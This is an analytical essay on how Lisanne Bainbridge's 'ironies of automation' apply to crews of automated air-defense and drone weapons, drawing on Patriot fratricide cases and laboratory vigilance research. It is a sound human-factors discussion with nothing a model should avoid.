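# Ironies of automation applied to operators of automated weapon systems

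## What the crews of automated weapons do

In an automated weapon system, machines carry out most of an attack. Sensors find an object, computers work out what it is and where it is going, and a missile, gun or drone engages it with little human involvement. Air defense missiles have worked roughly like this since the 1980s, and some small armed drones now do too. All of these systems still have crews, who do the residual tasks, meaning the work that automation leaves to people. These are usually monitoring, diagnosis and takeover. Takeover is an operator's move from watching the automation to deciding or controlling directly, and it includes a veto or an abort. The phrase "ironies of automation" comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating a process tends to leave people with its hardest parts and too little practice at them. Whether her argument holds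 for weapons depends a good deal on what their crews do day to day.

### One engagement, step by step

The US Army's Patriot is a truck-mounted missile system for shooting down aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Its crew can run it in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires on targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

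A Patriot battery has one radar, six to eight launchers and a control station. It needs about 90 soldiers, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' reference page *Patriot*, but only two to four of them sit in the control station. A tactical control officer approves targets, a tactical control assistant gives the launch commands, and a third soldier handles communications.

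A Patriot engagement begins when the radar detects something. The radar sweeps its beam electronically, and nobody in the station searches the sky. People contribute earlier, when the unit chooses which way the radar will face, because Patriot's older radars cover only a limited sector.

The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, the system's record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. The track appears on the screen as a symbol, and from this point the crew mostly deals with the symbol. A track that the computer has built from radio interference can look like any other.

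The computer next classifies each track as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or other object, largely from how it moves. The operator is expected to question the classification when something does not fit. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army began teaching operators how to do this only after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

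Identification is a separate step that determines whose object it is. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a US Army manual chapter, gives the possible answers as unknown, friendly and hostile. One source of evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder can be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Patriot has a separate switch for identification, with automatic and manual settings. In either setting, the crew can use information the radar does not supply, such as known flight routes, the wider air picture sent by data link, or voice messages from headquarters. A wrong identification can lead to fratricide, also called friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's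 own or allied forces.

The computer also estimates where an incoming missile will land and ranks the threats. In *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* (2026), an interview with the defense news site TWZ, retired Colonel David Shank explained that defenders let a ballistic missile fall if it is heading for uninhabited desert.

Up to this point, the two modes look much the same to the operator. They differ at authorization. In semi-automatic mode, the officer checks the target against the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may shoot, and the assistant gives the command. In automatic mode, the sequence continues without them. The people, the screen and the track are the same in both modes, but if the crew does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode.

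Launch and guidance are automatic in both modes. The computer sends the firing command by cable or radio to a launcher that may stand several kilometers away. Older Patriot missiles fly toward the target on commands from the ground, then pick up the radar energy that bounces off it and relay that signal to the ground computer. The newer PAC-3 uses its own radar for the last stretch and destroys the target by hitting it. The operator's only control over a missile in flight is to abort it, an option Hawley includes in his account of the decision cycle. If the missile reaches its target, the crew and the computer assess whether it worked and whether to fire again, though against a ballistic missile the battery may send a second interceptor before anyone knows whether the first one worked.

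The crew can contribute only during the decision window, the seconds between a usable track appearing and the last moment when firing, or stopping the shot, still works. White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats* quotes a Patriot officer as saying there may be as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage.

### In the loop, on the loop

Writers on military automation describe these arrangements by the person's place in a control loop. Under in-the-loop control, as Hawley defines it, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. "Out of the loop" usually describes a weapon that runs with no possibility of human intervention, but psychologists also use the phrase for an operator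 who is nominally in charge but no longer follows what the automation is doing.

Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves its operator from in the loop to on the loop. Semi-automatic operation extended what crews already did with Hawk, an earlier air defense missile. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave approval and the computer ran the engagement, which made sense because almost anything at that altitude would be a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode at all. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take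 part in each one.

Public descriptions of Patriot often don't distinguish between its semi-automatic and automatic modes. CSIS calls Patriot engagements nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring a person. A soldier quoted by U.S. Air Forces Central said "it's always a person who actually hits the fire button." Both descriptions fit semi-automatic mode but not automatic mode as Hawley describes it.

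Even when accurate, the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to what an operator can accomplish. An operator in the loop who presses the button because the symbol is marked hostile adds nothing to the computer's answer. An operator on the loop might well prevent a bad shot, given a second source of information, time to use it and a control that can influence the engagement. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode offers little such control, because it is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement short of stopping it.

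He also criticizes the official requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons. Nobody has clearly defined it, he writes, and in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. This is a practitioner's judgment, and he offers no measurements to support it. A measurement would have to cover both situation awareness and the degree of automation. Situation awareness is an operator's current grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The degree of automation is how much of a task, from sensing to action, the machine performs.

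### Other weapons and what they leave to people

Aegis, the combat system on many US and allied warships, links radar, computers and missiles, and its designers made it highly automated from the start, according to TWZ's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. Its crews can control the automation more finely than Patriot's switch allows. A naval training text on Integrated Publishing's website explains that operators manage the main programs through "doctrine statements", rules that set what the computer will do by itself when a target meets certain conditions. Crews can therefore make much of their decision hours before a target appears. During the watch, a larger team than Patriot's works in the ship's combat information center, sorting out ambiguous tracks, radioing unidentified aircraft and adjusting the rules. The captain, or an officer to whom the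 captain has delegated the authority, gives permission to fire.

Short-range guns are more automated, because they are the last defense against a missile that has got past everything else. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) collects public information on 28 air defense systems. One is Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun with a range of about two kilometers. Its manufacturer says it automatically runs the whole process from surveillance to destruction, including choosing the next target. The exporter of the Russian AK-630M-2 says the gun mount operates fully automatically except for filling and loading the ammunition belts. Apart from such chores, the crew mainly decides when to switch the gun to automatic and when to hold fire because friendly aircraft are near.

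Watts and Bode acknowledge that much of this is sales material and warn that open sources on autonomy can be vague or contradictory. Their entry for Crotale, a French short-range missile system, is an example. They place its operator on the loop with a time-limited veto, but the trade description they quote as support mentions only overriding the software's choice of sensor, not vetoing the shot.

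Rocket interceptors such as Israel's Iron Dome work similarly but fire small missiles instead of shells. The computer predicts where each rocket will land and selects those headed for places worth defending, while operators supervise and authorize the launches. Automation is also reaching ordinary vehicle guns. Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* that the Army has tested software that helps a vehicle-mounted weapon hit a drone while both are moving. The software does part of the gunner's aiming.

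With large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, automation has mainly taken over the flying. A pilot and a sensor operator work from a ground station that may be on another continent, and software can hold the aircraft on its route for hours. The tasks left to people make up most of the attack. They search the video, judge who or what is in it, release the weapon and, if the missile follows a laser, keep the laser on the target until impact. A commander or a controller with the troops on the ground normally clears the strike.

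Small attack drones reverse this division at the last moment. The operator typically flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks on to it, and software then steers the final stretch. Designers added this feature largely because jamming tends to cut the radio link close to the target. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, can use the same kind of guidance after a radar operator has directed the pilot to the right area. A person still finds the target, judges it and chooses when to lock on. If the link fails after lock-on, no one can abort the attack.

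### A watch

Most of what the public can read about life on a Patriot site comes from the US military's own press offices. Crews in the Gulf region worked 24-hour shifts every third day, according to a platoon leader in Brown, in *Patriots*. A 24-hour shift is not 24 hours at a screen, and Brown does not describe how the crew divided it. The people at the console can be quite junior. Brown's tactical control assistant was a private first class, near the bottom of the enlisted ranks, and the control officer whom White interviewed was a first lieutenant. (Job titles in these accounts may be out of date: Terrill (2026), in *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS*, reported that the Army would merge air and missile defense roles into a new specialty from October 1, 2026.)

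Most shifts pass without an engagement. Major General Michael Vane, whose question prompted the Army Research Laboratory to study Patriot crews in 2004, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." U.S. Air Forces Central reported that one battalion went through a long deployment in the Gulf region without firing a missile at a hostile target. Crews spend their time on maintenance, inspections and drills, including simulated air battles run on the system's built-in trainer. *It Takes Five to Tango* (Gary, 2017) describes soldiers who looked after launchers and did not sit at the consoles, but kept the same 24-hour shifts. It describes their drills and maintenance as monotonous, and their sergeant warned that "complacency kills." An Army press office has little reason to exaggerate boredom, so this account of monotony probably deserves some weight.

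That picture comes from quiet deployments, but 2026 has brought heavy fighting. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* describes the Army's air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defense fight in American history. When TWZ interviewed Shank in March, US and partner crews had been under Iranian missile and drone attack for four weeks, and he cited reports of more than 1,500 launches at the United Arab Emirates alone. A crew in a barrage has too much to attend to, whereas a crew on a dull night has too little. Hawley has doubts about automatic mode but accepts it for such attacks, because operators who tried to approve every step could fall hopelessly behind.

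The authority to fire often lies outside the control station. Army officers command the Patriot units, but a joint air defense commander, usually from the Air Force, controls their fire and can delegate the decision downward. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot. White's control officer relied on higher echelons to tell the crew what was a threat, and Shank described a decision maker who directs a lower echelon to engage a particular target. There may be time to consult higher echelons about an aircraft, but Hawley points out that there often is not for a ballistic missile, so commanders who want the battery to fire in time have to give permission in advance, through the rules of engagement and the choice of mode. The lieutenant at the console then has to notice, within the decision window, any track that should be an exception to that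 permission.

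## Bainbridge's argument and its transfer to weapons crews

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, not weapons crews. Operators in these plants sit in a control room and keep an industrial process close to its targets. She also took some examples from airliner cockpits. She used "irony" for a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Her main example was that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. The five-page paper reports no experiment of her own. It draws on other people's studies, a few observations about plants and a good deal of reasoning, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others.

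Each step is easier to judge with a hypothetical example. An air defense battery is in automatic mode on a quiet night. A friendly jet is flying home low and fast with a broken transponder, and the computer classifies it as a cruise missile. The battery will fire unless the lieutenant at the console stops it.

### What designers leave to the operator

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove them from the system. Designers make mistakes too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems, although people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. The larger problem is that operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since no one chose them because people do them well or because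 they belong together, and says designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

The designers of the imagined battery could specify a cruise missile's speed, altitude and type of course, but not every way in which a friendly aircraft might match that description. The lieutenant has to handle those cases, along with the radio traffic, the state of the launchers and the choice of mode. Many of these leftover tasks are easy, but the important ones are the cases for which neither the designers nor the lieutenant has a rule.

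### What a takeover requires

Bainbridge argues that taking over a process requires manual skill. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting, the output moves smoothly to its new level after a few actions. A novice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual.

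In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, Strauch describes a cruise-ship accident that fits this closely. Two senior officers entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, then widened its steering limits to silence the alarms. They handed the watch to the second mate, who saw the ship turning too sharply and took manual control. His corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Strauch, a former accident investigator, had worked on the case.

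The lieutenant's manual skill at the console is being able to call up the track's speed and altitude, change its classification and hold fire without having to search for the right key. This is a more limited skill than a helmsman's steering, but a decision window of 30 seconds leaves little time for mistakes with the keys.

The lieutenant also needs long-term knowledge. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to use an understanding of the process to work out a new response. Bainbridge argues that this understanding develops only through use, with feedback on what worked, and that people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. People retain little classroom theory without practical exercises. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In the imagined battery, the lieutenant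 needs to know that this computer sometimes mistakes a low-flying jet for a cruise missile, and what such a jet's track tends to look like. Someone who has never sorted tracks by hand may have read about the error in a manual without learning to recognize such a track.

Bainbridge also discusses the operator's current mental picture, which she calls working storage and later writers treat as part of situation awareness. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process. Because this picture takes time to build, plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once acts on minimal information. The lieutenant's most useful knowledge might be that four jets flew out an hour ago and only three have come back. A crew that had handled each aircraft itself would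 probably know this, but one that had only watched the symbols might have to ask, and the missile could be launched before the answer came.

All three requirements depend on the operator doing the work. Bainbridge presents this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could perform.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Between takeovers, the operator monitors. Bainbridge cites the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance research to show that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling a supervisor may not help either,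 since the supervisor is out of practice too. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan, and alarms reached the control center almost immediately. Strauch recounts that for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a harmless gap in the flow. Their supervisors agreed, and the operators twice restarted the pumps, which pushed out more oil.

The operators Bainbridge described had alarms. When a weapon system misclassifies a jet as hostile, nothing warns the crew that the classification is wrong, because the computer processes the jet like any other hostile track. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but this failure looks exactly like normal operation.

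Bainbridge considers it a more serious problem that a plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. She calls this monitoring task impossible. If designers can fully specify a decision, the computer makes it faster than a person can, using more variables and more precise criteria, so no one can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is hard to say why that judgment should now prevail.

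That conclusion goes too far for the lieutenant, because it depends on the words "fully specify". The lieutenant cannot recompute the track's speed and heading, and has no reason to try. But the radar data may not show whose aircraft it is, and a flight schedule or a voice on the radio can contradict the computer without the lieutenant redoing its calculations. The impossibility therefore applies to checking a computer against evidence it has already used, and much less to checking it against evidence it lacks. The lieutenant still needs time to consult that evidence and a reason to do so. After thousands of correct classifications, the likelier outcome may be automation bias, which means acting on a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence.

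Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for the people who do it, because it is "very boring but very responsible" and gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching gave those operators some practice, but a Patriot crew that switches to semi-automatic mode on a quiet night gets almost none, because there are no targets to engage.

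Bainbridge tentatively inferred from the earlier steps that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She called this "perhaps the final irony". Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice on the job, while those at a very reliable plant have to get it separately. She did not promise that training would be enough. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her use of "irony" to the field's own standard remedies, including training, which can also make a problem worse.

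### From the process plant to the battery

Bainbridge's easiest case is a process that can shut down simply and cheaply, which she recommends it do automatically. She then turns to processes that someone or something must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Air defense is harder than either because it may have no safe state to return to. People at the defended site may die if the lieutenant holds fire on a cruise missile, and a crew may die if the battery fires on a jet.

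Commanders have tried to create a safe state. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot unit had shot down a British jet, units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire in automatic mode without a further human step. Hawley reports that the second shootdown happened under this arrangement, after an officer ordered the launchers to ready without intending to fire. The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defense, which largely took them out of the fight. This did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. The lack of a safe state strengthens Bainbridge's argument about the operator's mental picture, since the crew cannot stop the process while they work out what is going on.

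Unlike a plant's faults, an enemy can also study the control system, and has every reason to look for cases the designers had no rule for, for instance by making a missile fly like something else. Designers can protect against this by defining targets broadly. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, explain that air defense systems look for a range of possible target profiles, because a narrow definition could miss a missile that flew slightly slower than expected or came from a different angle. But a broad definition is likely to take in more friendly aircraft, so the misclassified jet is partly a result of guarding against deception. The possibility of deception strengthens Bainbridge's points about leftover tasks and about knowledge, because the crew must reason about cases that nobody has seen. It also means that months of correct classifications in peacetime are little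 evidence of how the computer will perform against someone trying to fool it.

An active enemy weakens her argument in one respect, because the half-hour limit applies to displays on which little happens, and a great deal happens during a barrage. Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She concludes that automation helps most when workload is high, which supports using automatic mode against a mass attack. Yet she also quotes a 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it more often when loads were heavy. A crew that behaved this way would trust the computer on the quiet night, despite having time to check its decisions, and override it during the barrage without time to check. The misclassified jet would also still be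 a rare event, hidden among many genuine targets.

Air defense differs most from a plant in the feedback operators get. Bainbridge notes that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct their mistakes. Most air defense crews never fire at a real target, and those that do may not learn what happened. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to Bode and Watts, official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those launched at Israel. A congressional report put the share at less than 9%. The crews can hardly have learned much from the results at the time, since governments could not agree on them after months of analysis.

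Bainbridge's argument about long-term knowledge is stronger for weapons crews than for the operators she described. Her operators were losing knowledge they had once had, which is fairly described as skill decay, the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. An air defense crew may never have acquired the skill, and defense against ballistic missiles had no manual era to learn from. Simulated air battles help to fill the gap, but a simulator can only grade a crew on cases its designers thought of.

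Of Bainbridge's arguments, the one that manual skills deteriorate without use transfers least well to weapons crews. A veto is a single act, so an unpractised operator can't make the system oscillate, as one controlling an industrial process by hand can. The argument fits large drones better because software has taken over much of their flying, but it applies to the pilot's handling of the aircraft, not to the crew's judgment of who is in the video.

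### How the argument reached the US Army

Hawley had argued much of this to the Army long before the 2003 shootdowns. In 1992 he was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defense school. The Army was pleased with Patriot's automatic mode after the Gulf War, but Hawley read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. When conversations with system and training developers had no effect, he set out the argument in a paper but did not publish it. The Army Research Laboratory published a version 13 years later.

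*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for commanders, designers and trainers, applies Bainbridge's argument to weapons crews by treating air defense as a form of process control. Operators interpret displays of the equipment and the outside world, decide what to do, and act, and the displays then show how the situation has changed. On this view, an air defense battery and a refinery have the same basic structure, so research on one applies to the other. The analogy is reasonable for the work at the console. It is weakest for feedback, because a crew that seldom fires has few chances to see the effects of its decisions.

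Hawley and colleagues then trace how the operator's job changed. Early gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. Computers of the 1960s and 1970s helped commanders assign targets to units. Patriot put some of the decision-making into the weapon itself, so its operators became supervisors of an automated process. To explain which tasks were left to operators, Hawley and colleagues go beyond Bainbridge and draw on research about how designers divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts advised giving each the tasks it does best. By 1970 another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, was associated with a simpler rule, "let the machine do it", which leaves people whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate.

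The flaw, they argue, is that the leftover tasks can make an unreasonable job in two ways. The operator may have too much work or too little, and too little can be more troublesome. Or the tasks may not form a coherent whole, so the operator never develops a working model of the process. This improves on Bainbridge's remark about an arbitrary collection because it explains why such a collection does harm. The lieutenant who handles only the exceptions never sees how the computer deals with ordinary tracks, so he or she has little basis for recognizing an exception.

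Hawley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. Army boards of inquiry had criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues observed that crews learned facts about the system in classrooms and button sequences in simulators, but got little practice in the step between, deciding what to do. Training of this kind gives crews rules for the same cases the computer has rules for.

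Their evidence comes mostly from aviation, industry and laboratories, and they call many of their own conclusions rules of thumb. Hawley recalls that a warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". It is hard to judge how much this remark supports the theory, because Hawley is the only source for it, the 1992 draft remains unpublished, and the 2005 version discusses the shootdowns and so cannot count as a forecast of them. Hawley himself claims only that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors automation will produce, but not how many or when.

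### The dangerous middle ground, and automating the rest

By 2017 Hawley was using a phrase from the design writer Donald Norman to describe Patriot's position, the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The computer is not reliable enough to run without people, and the people supervising it cannot reliably step in when it fails.

Some invented numbers show why the middle ground could be worse than what came before. If a computer mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a target, and a crew that does much of the work by hand catches four out of five of these errors, one friendly aircraft in 500 comes under fire. If the computer's error rate then halves to one in 200, but the crew, with less to do and more trust in the machine, catches only one error in ten, mistaken shots more than double, to about one in 220. If the computer improves to one error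 in 1,000 and the crew is just as inattentive, the rate falls to about one in 1,100, the lowest of the three. A better computer leads to more mistaken shots when the share of errors the crew misses rises by a larger factor than the computer's error rate falls.

The last of those cases is also the basis of the main objection to Bainbridge. The objection is that the ironies are temporary effects of incomplete automation, and that engineers should complete it so that no operator is left to lose attention or skill. Bainbridge's own paper offers some support, because she called for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds rather than relying on the operator. Hawley and colleagues also concede that people add little when designers can completely specify the task.

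The objection has also grown stronger since 1983, because Bainbridge's first step assumes that machines do only what designers can specify. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* uses "automated" for systems that follow clear rules on unambiguous data and "autonomous" for those that generate alternatives and decide under uncertainty. An autonomous system could take over some of the tasks that designers could not automate and left to operators. In 2005 Hawley and colleagues still treated problem-solving in unfamiliar situations as work for human operators alone. Software now does a good deal of this work, so the case for keeping a lieutenant at the console cannot rest on the assumption that only people can do it.

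Later reviews of Bainbridge's argument give the objection mixed support. *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed case studies from three fields that depend on technology. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained and new ones had appeared. In cloud computing, for example, cheap computing could make systems less dependable when developers used it to bypass company procedures. The review concluded that greater dependence on technology increases the need for skilled, well-practiced people as a last line of defense, but acknowledged that published cases could not show how widespread the problems were. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge) applies the ironies to high-frequency trading, where computers also act far faster than their supervisors, and contrasts trading's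 uneven history with aviation's good safety record.

Strauch, too, considers the ironies unresolved, and adds that automation can hide an operator's weaknesses. In 1994 a turboprop crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had twice failed qualifying flight tests before passing them. He routinely let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, but it did not control airspeed, and in cloud and snow he let the speed fall too low. Similarly, an air defense crew's weaknesses could go unnoticed through a long deployment if the computer made no mistakes.

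The accidents in Strauch's paper make Bainbridge's mechanisms believable, but they cannot show that automation makes a system less safe overall. Accident files record failed takeovers but leave out most successful ones and the errors that automation prevented. Strauch also reports a trend that supports the objection. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, but when he wrote, the country's latest fatal airliner accident dated from 2013. Cockpits had become far more automated in between. Strauch attributes the improvement to better procedures, oversight and training as well as more reliable technology, so automation does not explain all of it. Still, pilots can become worse at taking over while flying becomes safer, which is also possible with the invented numbers.

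Better automation does not, by itself, remove the operator. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems for reasons other than efficiency, among them the public's refusal to accept high-risk systems with no human component. For weapons, the US formally requires positive human control. While such a requirement is in force, a better computer leaves the operator at the console with fewer errors to learn from. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher quoted by Strauch, calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Bode and Watts describe the resulting roles in air defense as "minimal but impossibly complex".

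Removing the lieutenant would also shift some of the human work elsewhere. Someone would still decide when to switch the battery on, where to point its radar and which tracks should count as targets, and a mistake in those settings could affect every later engagement. An army would also need evidence that it had crossed the middle ground. That evidence would be hard to get because engagements are few, their results can remain in dispute for years, and the next enemy may behave differently from the last. The case for automating the rest is strongest where almost nothing friendly could meet the firing criteria, as with Safeguard. Where a battery operates among airliners and returning jets, an army would need far better evidence before removing the person who knows that the fourth jet has not come back.

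## Laboratory evidence on watching for rare events

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on monitoring from research that began in the Second World War. British aircraft were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and their radar operators spent long flights watching for a submarine's blip. The operators were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on the attention of tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the request to 1943. Mackworth set out to establish how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be.

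Mackworth built a simple imitation of the operator's job, called the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A person watched a six-inch pointer go round a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the person had to report each skip, so at least 99 of every 100 movements called for no response. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half hours with a half-hour break between.

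In Mackworth's experiment, detection fell by about a tenth in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a watch the vigilance decrement. People who took a break recovered fully. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with encouragement to try harder, their detection rose sharply. The encouragement may have had little to do with this, since Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, treat the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth also told some people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was crossing a danger zone, and that made no difference either. Feedback on performance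 helped, but air defense crews seldom get any.

Measured attention declines more gradually than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to about 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. The decline also begins well before the half-hour mark. According to a 1974 review cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the eventual loss usually occurs in the first 15 minutes.

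### Missing a signal or declining to report it

A count of missed signals does not show why the watcher missed them. They may have become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or may still half notice the double steps but want to be surer before reporting them. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained how signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes.

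The theory assumes that every event, signal or not, gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies at random. Signals give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so a weak signal can look like a non-signal. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. A hit is a signal that the observer reports, and a false alarm is a non-signal that the observer reports by mistake. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, two formulas recover what the observer is doing from the proportions of hits and false alarms:

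d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report.

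Suppose someone starts a watch with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. The table compares this with two hypothetical ways the hit rate could fall to 0.75.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, more reluctant | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.69 |
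| Later, inattentive one time in six | 0.75 | 0.042 | 2.41 | 0.53 |

In the second row, sensitivity has barely changed, and the watcher has mostly become more reluctant to report. If d′ had stayed at 2.93 and only c had moved to 0.69, the hit rate would still have fallen to 0.78, so the stricter criterion accounts for about 12 of the 15 lost percentage points.

A stricter criterion can be reasonable. For the lieutenant in the imagined Patriot battery, "reporting" would mean questioning the computer's classification of a track, and a false alarm could delay a shot at a real missile. The psychologist Angus Craig analyzed 30 studies and, according to Klein and Feltmate, found that people tend to begin a watch expecting too many signals and then reduce their reports toward the true rate. Much of the vigilance decrement may therefore be a sensible adjustment. A crew whose computer is almost always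 right would make the same adjustment and question it very rarely.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about how much of the vigilance decrement is a real loss of sensitivity. That year, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found no such loss, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock whose hand occasionally paused, found a clear one. Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss in the great majority of them, including many slower and easier tasks.

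Part of that loss may be an artifact of how d′ is calculated. In many modern tasks people make almost no false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to respond, only their hits can fall, and d′ drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had passed over much of the earlier literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree on that point.

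Inattention causes a similar problem. The third row of the table describes someone who stops attending to one event in six but, when attending, can still tell signals from non-signals as well as at the start. Yet this person's d′ falls further than the reluctant watcher's. The cause of the decline matters when choosing a remedy, because feedback or a clearer display might help someone who is reluctant or unsure but will do little for someone who is not looking.

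### Why watchers get worse

According to one family of theories, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. In support of this, the decrement tends to be steeper when signals are harder to tell from non-signals, and sleep loss makes it worse. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the rival idea that people stop trying. They had participants rate their workload and stress on two kinds of vigilance task, and concluded that the effort of attending caused the decrement.

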